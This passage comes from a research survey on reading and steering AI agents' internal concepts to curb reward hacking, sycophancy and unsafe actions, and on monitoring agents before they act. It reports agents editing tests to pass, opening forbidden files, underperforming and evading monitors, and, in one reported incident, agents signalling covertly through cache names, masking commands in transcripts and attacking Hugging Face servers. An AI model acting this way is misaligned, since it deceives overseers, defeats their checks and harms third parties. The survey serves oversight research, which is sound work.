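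*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also uses an autoencoder to find differences between answers. It then estimates how each difference affects an answer's chance of being chosen, such as a 15% higher win rate for answers with emojis.

### Changing what the model learns from a pair

Once a person has chosen an unwanted concept, Bhalla and colleagues offer four ways to discount it:

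- Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual tokens, that express the concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the concept to the training prompt. The model can then treat the behaviour as a response to the request, which is absent after training.
- Activation steering pushes the hidden state towards the concept during training, so the model has less need to learn it.
- Reward shaping subtracts a concept score from the reward.

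The fourth method is a reward based on a reading, so the paper isn't entirely an alternative to concept rewards. But DPO trains on fixed answers, so if a fixed model also supplies the concept scores, the policy can't change those scores.

The DPO loss shows how discounting works. Let *D* measure how much more the policy favours the chosen answer than the original model did, and let *S* measure how much more strongly the chosen answer expresses the unwanted concept. The loss for one pair is then

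−log σ(*βD* + *λS*)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*), and *β* and *λ* are chosen weights. At the start of training *D* is 0, and the strength of the push towards the chosen answer is proportional to σ(−*λS*). Without a discount this is 0.50. If *λS* is 2, it falls to about 0.12, so the pair teaches the policy roughly a quarter as much as before. The discount also weakens anything useful in the same pair.

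The team tested the methods by planting traits in the training data. After one such change, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. All four methods could reduce planted traits, although filtering single tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

### Results on style, safety and sycophancy

DPO on Dolci made answers more heavily formatted. Bhalla and colleagues targeted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes one at a time, and counted each by searching the output. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, often returning formatting to near its pre-DPO level with little loss of accuracy on general benchmarks.

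Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, because a probe for bold text, for example, partly detected a general style. Autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the formatting overall. These side effects hardly matter for emojis, but a developer who wants to discourage "altering the test" doesn't want to discourage reading tests as well.

DPO had also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. In models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of those requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers also worked poorly, and the refusal direction had less effect on the trained model. A model can apparently adapt to an intervention on its hidden state even when it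 isn't rewarded for a reading.

The results for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, were weak. The best method reduced praise for bad physics on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. On general tests of sycophancy, the model already scored high before DPO. A stronger reward-shaping penalty left sycophancy at about that level while benchmark accuracy fell.

The model became more willing to write the fan fiction even after the team removed matching examples from the DPO data. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a larger group of similar examples, and the team thinks other DPO examples strengthened the habit through related concepts.

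### When no single example contains the lesson

Critics of intentional design have asked whether choosing parts of an update differs from penalising a reading, since a model may learn the unwanted behaviour through parts that nobody named. The clearest evidence for this doubt comes from sycophancy.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studied how often a model gives in when a user wrongly disputes its answer. Olmo 3 gave in much more often after DPO, although its preference data contained no obvious examples of this. Most chosen answers came from a large Qwen model and most rejected ones from a small Qwen model, and the large one is over ten times as sycophantic. Olmo 3 seems to have learned this difference from many ordinary answers.

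Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment and tried to prevent the change. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the examples sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than chosen ones. Removing 30,000 pairs using a probe reduced sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping did little better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything.

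A penalty on what the model relied on worked much better. Let *m*(*h*) be the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and *v* the sycophancy direction. The penalty is the average of

[(*h*·*v*) × (∇*m*·*v*)]²

The first factor measures how active the concept is, and the second measures how strongly it affects the preference. Their product is similar to the concept contribution in the contribution reward, so this experiment is closer to Guide Labs' idea than the attention process reward model is. The trained model kept almost all the benchmark gains from DPO and was about as sycophantic as before DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Activation steering helped too, though less. But the answers were fixed, and training reduced the penalty directly through its gradient, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning could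 do the same.

The successful penalty put pressure on the model's internals, while filtering avoided that pressure but barely helped. The penalty made sycophancy only modestly harder to detect from the internals. The original direction's AUC for detecting it fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly trained linear probe still detected it perfectly.

### Selection during reinforcement learning

Filtering a fixed dataset avoids the feedback that makes concept rewards risky. The developer takes the readings from the original model before training, so the policy's later behavior can't change which examples it is trained on. Someone who thinks developers should never train on internals could reasonably accept this filtering.

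An agent in reinforcement learning keeps producing new training data, so the developer has to keep selecting which attempts to train on. In the earlier group of eight attempts, four were repairs, two edited the tests and two failed. If a reading flags both attempts that edited the tests and the developer discards them, the repairs get an advantage of about +0.71 and the failures about −1.41. If the reading misses one of the two, that attempt gets an advantage of about +0.63. Training then strengthens attempts that the reading misses, much as it would under a concept reward.

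Discarding an attempt also doesn't penalize it. A concept reward would push the agent away from both edited tests, but filtering only leaves them out of the update, so an agent that already tends to edit tests may keep doing so.

Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches using a 9-billion-parameter model on a version of the Countdown puzzle in which the model could find the target number in a file it had been told not to open. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Discarding those attempts prevented this in only one of three training runs. Subtracting a score for the forbidden action, read from the model's internals, nearly stopped the model from opening the file, and it solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without doing so.

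This is a strong result for a presence reward, although a program that logged access to the file could have supplied a similar penalty. The model could also solve the puzzles honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. Honest repairs may be much harder to learn in the coding case.

The same experiment compared two ways of training on the score. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through the score, but stayed between 87% and 90% when training used the score as a plain number. A new probe reached 97% to 98% accuracy in every case. The larger drop with gradients supports Nanda's view that differentiating through a probe is the greater worry, at least for this task.

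### Cost, knowledge and required concepts

Most of the work of selecting data comes before training. A developer has to train an autoencoder, run the model over the whole dataset, describe the clusters and have someone read the examples. Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoder on about 750 million tokens. After that, DPO on the filtered dataset takes no more compute than usual. A concept reward needs readings throughout reinforcement learning. These take little compute if the model already has a concept layer, but the developer must keep checking whether they are still accurate.

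Goodfire suggests using tools that use little compute during training and slower, more thorough ones to test the finished model. It acknowledges that the tools may share assumptions and so miss the same things.

Selection has an advantage when a developer doesn't know what might go wrong, because a concept reward, concept ablation and the reliance penalty all need a list of concepts in advance. Nobody would have put dying fish on a list of unwanted concepts, but the search found them. However, searching the data can find only what shows up in the examples, and it can't distinguish between two agents that write identical text for different reasons.

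Filtering can forbid a concept but can't require one, except by leaving more examples that happen to favour it. Reward shaping can require a concept if the developer reverses the sign of the concept score. Bhalla and colleagues made a model steadily more playful this way, though its benchmark results declined. They required the model's answers to sound playful, which is different from requiring the model to base a decision on a concept.

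Fel and colleagues wrote rules of the second kind, but only for images. One rule required a classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue when it was visible and by the ears otherwise. Hiding parts of the pictures confirmed that the classifier followed the rule. The underlying image model was frozen, so training couldn't change what the concept readings meant.

Reversing the reliance penalty would not be enough to extend this to the coding agent, because the penalty squares each contribution. The reversed penalty would reward a strong influence from "the user's instruction" in either direction, including towards ignoring the user. A contribution reward keeps the sign, so it could in principle require the instruction to count towards the repair.

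## Reading an agent's decision before it acts

Guide Labs' other proposal is to monitor an agent while it works, usually after its training has ended. The monitor would read the agent's concepts at each decision point, so a developer could step in before the agent acted. Training would put no pressure on the readings as long as the developer didn't use them to choose or score training examples. But the monitor has to judge each step without knowing how the task will end, and it has to do this hundreds of times in a long task.

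### The action, the reasoning and the internal state

Suppose the coding agent is about to change the expected value in a test. A monitor can inspect the action, which here is the command the agent has submitted to the file editor. A program can hold the command and check it before running it. The command shows exactly which file will change, and checking it requires no access to the model. But it doesn't show why the agent chose the change, and a harmful plan can consist of commands that each look ordinary.

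The agent's written reasoning may reveal the plan several steps earlier. Because it is in plain language, a second language model can read it and notice a scheme that nobody thought to list in advance. This works only if the agent writes down the relevant part of its plan.

The internal state just before an action is the model's hidden state after it has processed everything so far and before it writes the command. This state can contain information the agent never puts into words, and it exists even when the agent writes no reasoning before acting. However, a probe or concept layer detects only the concepts in its library, so an agent with a scheme nobody anticipated might produce no unusual reading.

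### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that some of them did not keep to this task. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

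Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the specified vulnerability gave them no way in. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags directly but believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

A monitor of actions would have had trouble detecting how this began. The first message on the main board was the name of a directory that an agent created in a package repository's cache, using only the permissions needed to install software. The agent's reasoning before it posted was much easier to interpret, and included the line "Could communicate via cache names!"

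The record of actions also became less reliable. Some agents developed a way to show one command in their transcript while running another, and METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One explanation METR considers is that OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. If that's right, leaving this text out of the reward helped preserve it as evidence.

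The evidence was still hard to read because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the analysis, at an estimated cost of $400,000. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. A live monitor that uses a language model to read reasoning could have the same problems.

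The incident also shows that an agent can recognise a bad action and still take it. According to METR, agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and tended to help their peers. A LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. A reading for "outside the task" might have been high both in agents that joined and in agents that stayed out. It would then have given a person good reason to look, but would have been a poor predictor of which agents would join. The investigators worked from transcripts and messages, so the incident doesn't show whether internal readings would have given an earlier warning.

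### Less evidence in written reasoning

Agents may not keep writing so openly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains such information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

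In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. Testers had pushed it to evade the monitors, so these results show what the model can do under instruction. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning.

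Changes in architecture could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more of its work between one written token and the next. The safety researchers Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Looped transformers strengthen the case for internal readings, although a probe developed for an ordinary transformer may need considerable changes to work on them.

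### Probes before a tool call

The most direct attempt to read an agent's state before it acts is *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two researchers at the bank Barclays. They used the open models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, with records of multi-step tool use published by NVIDIA. At each step they gave the model everything up to the decision, averaged its hidden states over the last 32 tokens, and converted the average into sparse autoencoder features. One probe uses these features to predict whether the step needs a tool, and a second uses them to predict whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk.

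They propose that a system could use the predictions to allow an action, send it for review or block it. For example, it might pause when the first probe indicates that a tool is needed but the agent isn't about to call one. The experiments measure the probes' predictions but don't include a working system that blocks actions.

The tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of new steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, and about half of the steps needed a tool. The risk probe was right on 90.3% of test calls for GPT-OSS. A probe that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk, but the risk probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and labeled 20 of the other 918 high-risk. The risk labels came from keywords, and every step that involved authentication counted as high-risk, including legitimate logins.

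The labels for tool need came from the next action in NVIDIA's records, which may differ from what the model would do, so the probe predicts what the task requires. When Tatsat and Shater had GPT-OSS act on the recorded tasks, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. The probe could therefore help catch missed tool calls. The result also shows that the hidden state can contain the information that a tool is needed even when the model doesn't call one.

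Gemma was a more extreme example on a second benchmark, where it called a tool on 98.5% of the steps that didn't need one, although the probe agreed with the correct answer on 77.7% of all steps. A developer who treated the probe's output as Gemma's decision would often have been wrong.

The features behind the predictions don't explain much either. For GPT-OSS, two of the top tool-need features are labeled "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", which describe the material more than a reason to call a tool. Probes that used the hidden states directly were more accurate on the NVIDIA data, but the study kept the autoencoder because people can inspect its features. Removing the ten most important features changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in four of ten cases. Because this changed only the probe's input, the study shows that the hidden states contain information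 about tool need, but not that the model uses it. The GPT-OSS test set had about 2,000 steps and the replay had 760 episodes, so a typical task was probably only a few steps long.

### Signs of cheating while a model writes

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of cheating, a concept closer to the one a coding agent's developer would want to monitor. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers that exploit the rules used to grade them, mixed in different proportions with ordinary instructions. Their monitor uses autoencoder features from the last four layers to estimate, for each token, the probability that the model is cheating.

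They trained the monitor only on models fine-tuned entirely on cheating or entirely on ordinary answers, then applied it to models fine-tuned on a mix of the two. They compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgment of each answer. On the mixed models, the monitor had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

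The signal appeared at different times in different models. In Llama, it was strongest near the start of the written reasoning and then weakened. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. Falcon's signal rose late when the training data contained little cheating and was more even when the data contained a lot. A reading at one fixed point could therefore work for one model and miss most of the signal in another.

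The evidence for early warning is weaker than this pattern suggests. The classifier learned to distinguish two differently trained models, so a high reading near the start may reflect a general habit of cheating rather than a decision to cheat on this task. The F1 scores also come from answers without written reasoning, for which the monitor averages over the whole answer before classifying it, so they don't measure how accurate it would be halfway through. Wilhelm and colleagues tested for presence only, with at most 512 tokens of reasoning and no agent tasks.

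### A direction that controls tool calls

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, noticed that replacing one verb in a coding request, such as "write" with "discuss", could switch Qwen3-8B from calling a tool to answering in text. The model marks a tool call with its first token, so they could study the decision as a single prediction. To test whether the model used a particular internal signal to decide, they changed the signal and checked whether the model still called a tool.

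The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb, with one "write" prompt and one "discuss" prompt in each pair. For 300 of the pairs, they subtracted the layer 24 hidden state for the "discuss" prompt from the one for the "write" prompt, then averaged the differences to get a single direction. In tests on the other 200 pairs, adding this direction to the hidden states for the "discuss" prompts produced a tool call every time, and subtracting it from those for the "write" prompts prevented every call.

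The team also applied the direction in simulated telecom support conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and up to 43 tools. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it caused a tool call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have answered in text. A random direction of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Six other models showed the same general pattern, with varying strength.

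The model evidently uses this direction, since removing it stopped calls the model would otherwise have made. In the longer conversations, though, the model still made most of the calls, so the direction only partly determined them. Gong and colleagues tested individual decision points in those conversations and didn't measure how removing the direction affected a whole task.

The formatting instructions for tool calls gave the model a strong tendency to make them, which complicates monitoring. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral request and 0.004 with a request to discuss something. Features that respond to requests for discussion suppress the tendency, while a request to write something mostly leaves it in place. An agent might therefore act because nothing held it back, and a monitor looking for a concept that favoured the action could find very little. In the coding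 case, a weak reading for "the user's instruction" might matter as much as a strong one for "passing the check".

The direction also concerns only whether the model calls a tool. The coding agent uses the same file editor to repair the program and to change the test, so even a perfect reading of the direction wouldn't distinguish the repair from the change to the test.

### Finding when the agent decided

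Qwen3-8B wrote no reasoning before its tool calls in these experiments. The difference between the two types of prompt grew sharply between layers 20 and 23 at the last position of the prompt, so the decision formed during the computation for a single token. A decision can also develop over hours. The agent that started the main message board in July learned that it could create directories, and about seven hours later it decided that its task was impossible and used a directory to ask for help.

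A developer can locate a decision in a saved trajectory by resampling. Suppose the trajectory ended with an edited test. The developer restores the agent's text and files as they were after the first step, lets the agent continue 20 times with new random choices, and counts how many continuations edit the test. The developer then does the same from the second step, the third, and so on. If *s*₁, …, *s_k* are the first *k* steps, the count estimates

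*p_k* = P(the agent edits the test | *s*₁, …, *s_k*)

For practical purposes, the agent has decided once *p_k* is close to 1 and stays there. An invented example might look like this:

| Restart after | Restarts that edit the test, out of 20 |
|---|---:|
| Reading the user's request | 3 |
| The first failed repair | 5 |
| The second failed repair | 9 |
| Writing that the expected value "looks outdated" | 19 |
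| Opening the test file | 20 |

The largest change comes at a sentence in the reasoning, before the agent opens the test file. A monitor that reads the hidden state only at the edit could still block it, but would miss what the agent was considering after the second failed repair. A 2025 study by Bogdan and colleagues, cited by Wilhelm and colleagues, found that only some parts of a model's written reasoning have much causal effect on the result. A developer may therefore need to examine only a few places closely.

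If the agent edited a test in 19 of 20 restarts from the request alone, no later step could count as the decision, because training would have given the agent a strong tendency to edit tests in that situation. Restarts also measure how the text so far affects the outcome, but they don't identify the concept responsible.

Twenty restarts are a small sample, so even if the agent edits the test in all of them, the true probability of that edit could be as low as about 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. Restarting 20 times after every step of a 200-step trajectory requires 4,000 continuations averaging about 100 steps each, as much work as 2,000 full trajectories. Starting with a few widely spaced steps and then narrowing the search would take far less computation, though it could miss a probability that rises and falls again. The developer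 also has to restore the agent's surroundings, which is feasible for a folder of code but not for another company's servers.

Developers can therefore use resampling before the agent goes into use to decide where to take readings, but it's too slow to run during a task.

### False alarms over a long task

A monitor that reads every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm on a fraction *f* of harmless steps, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless steps is

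1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer needs a per-step rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/200), or about 0.026%, which is one false alarm in roughly 3,900 steps.

| False alarms per reading | 10 readings | 50 readings | 200 readings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
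| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.026% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% |

The risk probe for GPT-OSS wrongly marked 2.2% of calls as high-risk. At that rate, 200 harmless calls would produce at least one false alarm about 99% of the time.

False alarms in a real task probably aren't independent. An agent that maintains login software might set off a probe for passwords at nearly every step, while an agent drawing charts might never set it off. If all the false alarms fell in the same 1% of trajectories, the chance of one in a given trajectory would be 1% instead of 87%. A developer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on whole trajectories. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless trajectories cause an alarm, the developer would need about 58 harmless trajectories in a row without an alarm.

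Even a 5% false-alarm rate per trajectory may be too high when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves tampering, and the monitor catches 90% of such cases. In 1,000 tasks it would raise about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. People who review the alarms may soon stop taking them seriously. A much larger share would be real during reinforcement learning on a task that the agent often cheats at.

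Repeated readings also improve the chance of detecting tampering. If tampering takes five steps and the monitor has a 30% chance of detecting it at each one, it has an 83% chance of detecting it at least once, again assuming independence. A developer can then use a stricter threshold, which lowers the number of false alarms. Reading fewer steps also reduces false alarms. If resampling shows that ten points in a 200-step task matter, a false-alarm rate of 0.51% per reading is enough to keep the chance of a false alarm during the whole task at 5%.

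### What deployed probes cost and catch

Google DeepMind already uses probes with its Gemini models, for a simpler job than reading an agent's decisions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research that informed those probes. The paper's probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's request, and predict whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. They still have to find a small amount of harmful text in a very long input.

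The probes are cheap because the model has already computed the hidden states. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same request. The difficulty is accuracy on long inputs. The team trained most of the probes on short requests and then tested them on requests padded with whole code repositories, with the harmless ones averaging over 900,000 tokens:

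| Method | False alarms, short ordinary requests | False alarms, long ordinary requests | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest average over a short window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

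Averaging dilutes the scores from a short attack with those from the harmless text around it. Using the highest scores avoids this, but a long input contains many more harmless tokens that might score highly, just as a long task contains many more harmless steps that might. The third probe, which the team selected for further experiments, averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, and it works well on both short and long inputs. A developer monitoring an agent would also have to choose how to combine readings from many steps, and averaging them over the whole trajectory would probably be a mistake.

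The selected probe was less reliable when attackers were careful. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The probe's misses on gradual attacks are more worrying for an agent monitor, because an agent's misbehaviour may also build up over many steps that look harmless.

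Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones go to the language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either method alone, although the error bars were wide. They also cite earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues, which found probes promising and cost-effective for detecting misuse.

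For an agent, this arrangement could remove many of the false alarms. If a probe flags 1% of harmless steps, a second check that correctly dismisses 97.4% of those flags would lower the false alarm rate to the required 0.026%, as long as the second check is no more likely to err on steps the probe got wrong. At an 8% referral rate, a 200-step task would need about 16 calls to the larger model, and the agent would have to wait for each answer before taking its next step.

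## Correcting a decision during the task

Suppose the monitor flags the coding agent just before it edits the test. The developer can stop the agent and ask a person, tell the agent to reconsider, return it to an earlier step to try again, or suppress or amplify a concept while the model runs. Guide Labs hopes developers will be able to correct decisions "mid-trajectory," which could mean any of these four, but only the last uses the concept layer to make the correction.

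| Correction | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | The act, which waits for approval | The agent's plan and internal state |
| Tell the agent to reconsider | The context, which gains a message | Everything the agent wrote before |
| Return to an earlier step and resample | The act, and the context after that step | The context before that step, and the agent's tendencies |
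| Suppress or amplify a concept | The internal state at the chosen tokens | The written context, and influences outside the concept |

Asking a person is the safest choice when the agent can't undo the act. It is also slow, and when tampering is rare the person will mostly be approving harmless steps. If the person refuses the edit, the agent receives the refusal as a message, but whatever led it to choose the edit is still there.

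### Messages and second attempts

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured how much a correction helps at different points in a task. They ran two agents, built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on coding tasks with simulated apps, household tasks in a text world, and online shopping. They returned to every step but the last in each of 1,864 trajectories, inserted a message, and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The message was a reflection by the agent's own model, a critic's feedback, advice based on past failures, or a next action written by a stronger model, and none of the messages came from a person. The team calls this steering, although it changes the agent's context rather than editing its hidden state.

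Corrections often made the agents do worse. On the app tasks, a message at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this drop is chance, because a successful run already has the top score and a rerun can only match or lower it. But correcting every run also lowered the Qwen agent's performance by 9.9 percentage points across all app tasks, including those it would otherwise have failed.

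Choosing when to intervene worked better. The team trained a monitor to estimate how much a message would help at each step, and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. Scores rose by 7.8 points on average, with gains ranging from 1.0 to 25.9. Correcting the agent as it worked gained 6.9 points on average, while waiting until the run had ended and then returning to an earlier step gained about 8.7. The monitor used measures of the model's uncertainty instead of concept readings, and the agents were failing at their tasks, not cheating.

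In the app tasks that Li and colleagues could rescue, the most helpful corrections came in the middle of the run, while the first step that a judge called wrong was typically in the last third. This suggests that a developer who waits for the coding agent to open the test file may correct it too late.

In the earlier resampling example, the agent edited the test in 19 of 20 restarts from the point where it had written that the expected value "looks outdated", so returning it to that point would usually produce the same edit. Going back to just after the second failed repair would lower the chance of the edit to 45%, and going back to the user's request would lower it to 15%.

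A developer could keep restarting until the monitor raises no alarm, but this selects for edits that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of edited tests, never raises a false alarm, and makes independent errors on each attempt:

| Restart after | Chance that an attempt edits the test | Share of accepted attempts with an edited test |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user's request | 15% | 1.7% |
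| The second failed repair | 45% | 7.6% |
| Writing that the value "looks outdated" | 95% | 66% |

Restarting from the last point is worst because almost every attempt is an edit, and the few honest repairs compete with the edits the monitor missed.

### Steering Steerling-8B

To steer Steerling-8B, Guide Labs scales a concept's embedding to length 1, giving a direction *e*, and adds *γe* to the hidden state at the positions the model is filling in. It does this in every layer from a chosen one onwards. A positive *γ* amplifies the concept and a negative *γ* suppresses it. For suppression, Guide Labs also lowers the logit of each token *y* that points in the concept's direction:

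new logit(*y*) = logit(*y*) − *s* × max(0, *e*·*W_y*)

Here *s* sets the strength. The maximum prevents the subtraction from boosting tokens that point in the opposite direction to the concept. When Guide Labs subtracted a publishing concept without the maximum, tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely for this reason.

This reduction is the same no matter how active the concept was. Suppressing "passing the check" this way might therefore make it harder for the agent to write ordinary words about tests, even when the concept had little effect on its choice.

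Guide Labs tested amplification on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model wrote 128 tokens from a fixed prompt, and a language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for fluency and coherence. Guide Labs combined the scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
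|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Mid-training improved both of steering's scores, but the combined score was still slightly below prompting's on the pretrained model. Guide Labs didn't repeat the prompting comparison after mid-training, so it isn't clear which method is better on the mid-trained model.

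In the pretrained model, roughly a third of the less frequent concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The team attributes this to the model never having encountered an injected concept during training. Mid-training therefore included four short phases that taught the model to respond to injected concepts. In a smaller comparison, adding these phases raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139, so they mainly improved the writing. The model also learned to activate the target concept in a single injection step.

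That is encouraging, but an average over random concepts is weak evidence about rare ones. "Changing the check instead of the thing it checks" is presumably much rarer in training text than state elections. The benchmark also measures whether the model can add a concept to a passage, whereas the coding agent's developer would want to keep a concept out of a decision.

The evidence for suppression comes from the demonstration in March 2026. Guide Labs took prompts on subjects such as weapons and self-harm from WildGuard, a public dataset, and tested two methods on the base model. One suppresses the concepts that are active in a harmful answer. The other, response steering, copies the concept activations of a reply such as "I cannot help with that" and applies them to the model. Together, the two methods reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. This was better than the result for a Llama model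 fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples, although the underlying models also differed.

The published example about explosives uses response steering. It shows that Guide Labs can make the model refuse, but not that suppressing the concepts behind the harmful answer would have been enough. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* cites work by Arditi and colleagues in which adding a single direction made ordinary models refuse even harmless requests, so a fuller test would also count refusals of harmless requests. For the coding agent, a refusal would prevent the edit but leave the program broken.

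Both of Guide Labs' tests score generated text. Neither test has the model call a tool, see the result and choose again, so they can't show whether a correction still holds at the next step.

### Training a controller to choose the feature

In these tests, Guide Labs chose which concepts to change. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, ICLR 2026) trains a small network, the controller, to make this choice at every token. The controller reads the hidden state at one layer and picks one of about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features to amplify. The language model stays frozen, and reinforcement learning rewards the controller according to the final answer. The abstract presents the resulting log of choices as a tool for understanding the model.

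The log can help locate decisions. The team looked for branch points, where the same text led to a right or wrong answer depending on which feature the controller amplified. A developer could look for similar points in a coding agent's trajectory, but the team found that feature labels alone were a poor guide to what would happen.

The improvements in the answers are mostly small. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 54.6% to 55.7%. Accuracy on MMLU rose by 3.3 points, but almost all of this came from giving answers in the right format. In a separate comparison, restricting the model to the four answer letters came within 0.36 points of the controller.

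On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the controller raised the safety score from 41.5% to 49.1%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the same classifier supplied both the reward and the final score. Amplifying the most active feature reached 48.0%, so the learned choice added little. The best evidence for the controller comes from ambiguous questions that test for social bias. It raised accuracy on them from 60.2% to 65.9%, while amplifying the most active feature gave no improvement.

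A controller trained on one task can also make the model worse at another. The one trained on MMLU lowered accuracy in school mathematics by 10.3 points. If a developer rewarded a controller whenever the coding agent's tests passed, the controller could learn to amplify features that lead the agent to edit the tests. The method trains the controller instead of the language model, but it still requires a reward that distinguishes repairing the code from editing the tests.

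### Edits to an agent's choice of action

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) tested steering on a decision that agents face. Before any tool runs, a model must choose whether to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. If a probe detects signs of a particular error, such as calling a tool when information is missing, the system adds a direction to the hidden state that should move the model to the right action.

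For Phi-3.5-mini, the correction was applied to 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones. It made 107 of the wrong decisions right, turned 46 into different mistakes, and left 47 unchanged. It also made 52 of the 93 right decisions wrong. The net gain of 55 right decisions doesn't show these losses or the 46 new mistakes.

In their example about flight requests, the correction makes the model ask for more information instead of calling a tool. This is right if the user forgot to name the departure city. If the available tools can't answer the request at all, the model should decline, so asking for a flight number replaces one mistake with another. If the user has already given all the necessary information, the original tool call was right and the question is unnecessary.

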